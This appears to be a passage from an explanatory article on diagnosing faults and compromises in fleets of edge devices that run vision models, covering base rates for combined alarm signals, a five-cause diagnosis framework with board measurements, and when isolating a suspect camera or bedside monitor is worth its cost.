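The operator could also require different signals, such as model outputs, network traffic and power use, to agree. Suppose each signal gives a false alarm in 1% of camera-hours and detects 90% of compromises in the hour they begin. In a month, the fleet has 720,000 camera-hours and one compromise.

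If two signals each give false alarms in 1% of hours, and those false alarms are independent, both will give one in the same hour 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the time. Suppose instead that a shared cause, such as heat, sets off every signal at once in 0.5% of hours. Each signal still has a false-positive rate of 1%, but half of its false alarms now come from the shared cause.

| Signals that must agree | Compromises detected | False alarms a month, independent | Real alarms | False alarms a month, shared cause | Real alarms |
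|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 7,200 | 1 in 8,000 | 7,200 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Two | 81% | 72 | 1 in 90 | 3,620 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Three | 73% | 0.7 | 1 in 2 | 3,600 | 1 in 4,900 |

Requiring signals to agree removes almost all false alarms when the signals are independent. When the false alarms share a cause, a second signal only halves them, and a third makes the alarms slightly less credible because more compromises are missed without many false alarms being removed.

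Several alarms in a fleet often share a cause. A firmware update can change a camera's traffic, outputs and timing on the same afternoon. A heatwave can slow the processor, raise power use and add noise to the images. If two measurements come from the same reporting program, a bug or an intruder in that program can alter both.

An operator who records temperatures and updates can move many of these hours to a separate queue. If this removes 95% of the shared-cause hours, two signals give about 200 false alarms a month instead of 3,620, and about 1 alarm in 245 is real. Someone still has to check the separate queue, because an attacker may strike during an update.

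Requiring signals to agree also helps only if an attack affects all of them. A printed pattern taped to a wall may change the model's outputs but not the traffic or the power use. A rule that requires all three to change would miss it, so the operator needs a separate rule for attacks that change only the outputs.

### Five causes of one drop in confidence

Darvishi's framework of November 2026 is designed to distinguish five possible causes of a drop in confidence. It compares readings from six areas: sensor health, inference, processor counters, accelerator and memory, power and temperature, and communication.

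Before deployment, the experimenter deliberately causes each problem and measures which readings change. For each problem, the table shows the area that responded most strongly, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the main action Darvishi suggests.

| Cause | Strongest response | Other clues | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing sensor | Sensor health, 0.96 | Inference changes too | Switch to another sensor |
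| Unfamiliar input | Inference, 0.93 | Sensor health stays almost normal | Change the model or its numerical precision |
| Malicious or abnormal software or traffic | Communication, 0.95 | Processor counters and inference change | Isolate the device or wait |
| Hardware fault | Accelerator and memory, 0.94 | Inference, processor and power change | Reset or reconfigure the accelerator |
| Heat or overload | Power and temperature, 0.95 | Processor and accelerator change | Adjust clock speed or workload |

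For the shop camera, a drop in confidence alongside poor sensor readings would suggest a dirty or failing lens. If the sensor readings were normal, an unfamiliar scene would be a more likely cause. Malware would be harder to identify if it stayed off the network, because network activity is its clearest sign.

The system analyses the last 24 sets of readings. It adjusts each reading for the camera's current settings, since a different model can legitimately use more memory. It also marks missing and outdated readings so that it doesn't treat a failed thermometer as a temperature of zero. It uses a graph of the hardware to restrict which readings can influence others. For example, it can attribute a drop in confidence to earlier sensor drift, but not the reverse.

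Causes can coincide, so the system scores all 32 combinations, including "nothing wrong". The score for a combination is

S = sum of the evidence for each cause in it + an adjustment for each pair of causes.

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose, with only two possible causes, the evidence is 3 for a failing sensor and 2 for unfamiliar input, and the adjustment for having both is −3. The scores and probabilities are:

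| Combination | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 0 | 3% |
| Failing sensor | 3 | 56% |
| Unfamiliar input | 2 | 21% |
| Both | 2 | 21% |

The failing sensor is the best guess, but that guess is wrong almost half the time. The system therefore keeps a list of plausible combinations, using a cutoff chosen on separate test data so that the list includes the right answer about 95% of the time. In this example the cutoff is 10%, which leaves three combinations, so the system treats the diagnosis as ambiguous.

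### Choosing and checking the response

When a diagnosis is ambiguous, the system considers only actions that are reasonable for the combinations still on the list, along with safe options such as waiting or calling a person. If no known combination fits, it considers only the safe options.

For each permitted action, the system predicts the effect on latency, energy use, answer quality and the remaining risk. It rejects actions that are too likely to break a limit, and becomes stricter as the diagnosis becomes less certain. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, including a penalty for rare but severe outcomes.

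The system also checks whether the action worked. The service must be back within its limits, the requested change must have taken effect, and the intended result must be visible. After switching sensors, for instance, the system must receive a healthy signal from the new one. If any of these checks fails, the system can undo the change, try something else or call a person.

Although the design is meant partly for security, it includes isolation only as a predefined safe option. The six standard actions are waiting, switching sensors, changing the model, adjusting resources, resetting the accelerator and moving the work to another computer. Darvishi warns that moving the work can spread a compromise if malware caused the slowdown.

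### Measured results from one board

Darvishi reports measurements from a ZCU104, a development board that combines processors with reconfigurable circuits. The tests used three vision models and problems introduced on purpose.

Across the three models, the system identified the exact combination of causes in 91.8% of test cases. The value of the extra readings is clearest for EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, where a simpler method using only inference readings was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the full system. Accuracy was 97.0% with one cause, 76.4% with all five at once, and 78.9% with three of the six areas missing.

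The response system restored service in 92.4% of cases where it acted, compared with 78.6% for a system that always applied the standard remedy for the most likely cause. Without the final check, the share of accepted recoveries that had not restored service rose from 1.1% to 7.4%. Diagnosis took about 45 milliseconds. Complete recovery, including the check, took a median of 0.2 seconds when the system switched sensors and almost a second when it moved the work elsewhere. Constant monitoring added 3.1% to latency and 4.1% to energy use.

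These results call for some caution. Darvishi doesn't give the number of test cases and calls the accuracies for pairs of causes provisional. The recovery figures are also slightly inconsistent, since a system that acts in 86.8% of cases and succeeds in 92.4% of those should restore service in about 80% of all cases, not the reported 87.4%. Cases that recovered while the system waited might explain the difference.

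The main limitation for security is that the "cyber" cases contained no real malware, only harmless imitations such as bursts of traffic, network delays and disturbances to running software. The system recognised 95.5% of these imitations, but that figure isn't a detection rate for real attacks. Darvishi also assumes that the processor supervising the system remains trustworthy.

The base rate matters for diagnosis too. The system wrongly reported a cyber problem in 2.2% of the cases of heat or overload. If the fleet had 1,000 such cases a month and one real compromise, it would get about 22 false reports of a cyber problem for each true one. That is far better than 4,200 to one, but a hot or overloaded camera would still be the most likely cause of such a report.

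### The cost of isolating the wrong device

Whether an alarm justifies isolation depends on the device. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of isolating a healthy device, and *L* the net loss that isolation prevents if the device is compromised. Isolation makes sense on average if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Wrongly isolating a shop camera might mean an hour without pictures and a phone call to the shop. But isolating a bedside monitor that uses a model to recognise dangerous heart rhythms could stop its alerts from reaching the nurses, and a patient could die. The costs below are invented, and money is a crude measure of harm to a patient.

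| Device | Cost of wrong isolation | Loss prevented by correct isolation | Isolate if the alarm is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop camera | $50 | $5,000 | 1% |
| Bedside monitor | $20,000 | $50,000 | 29% |

If the bedside monitors had the same alarm statistics as the cameras, one signal would not justify isolating either device. With two independent signals, 1 alarm in 90 would be real, which is just enough to justify isolating the camera but not the monitor. Three independent signals would justify isolating both. With the shared cause, however, even three signals would not justify isolating the camera.

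This supports the official warnings against automatic isolation where it could endanger people. For the bedside monitor, a better first response would be to block every connection except the one to the nurses' station and to send someone to the patient with a replacement. Full isolation could follow once the replacement was working. The alarm should also sound at the bedside without using the network.

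The shop chain also needs a limit on automatic isolation, because an ordinary update could make every camera look compromised, and isolating them all would leave the shops without pictures. The operator could let the system isolate at most ten cameras an hour and require a person to approve any more. Grouping the alarms by firmware version, as Nazar's search could do, would help that person spot a faulty update. But a malicious update could produce the same pattern, so the person should compare the firmware with the approved version before dismissing the alarms.
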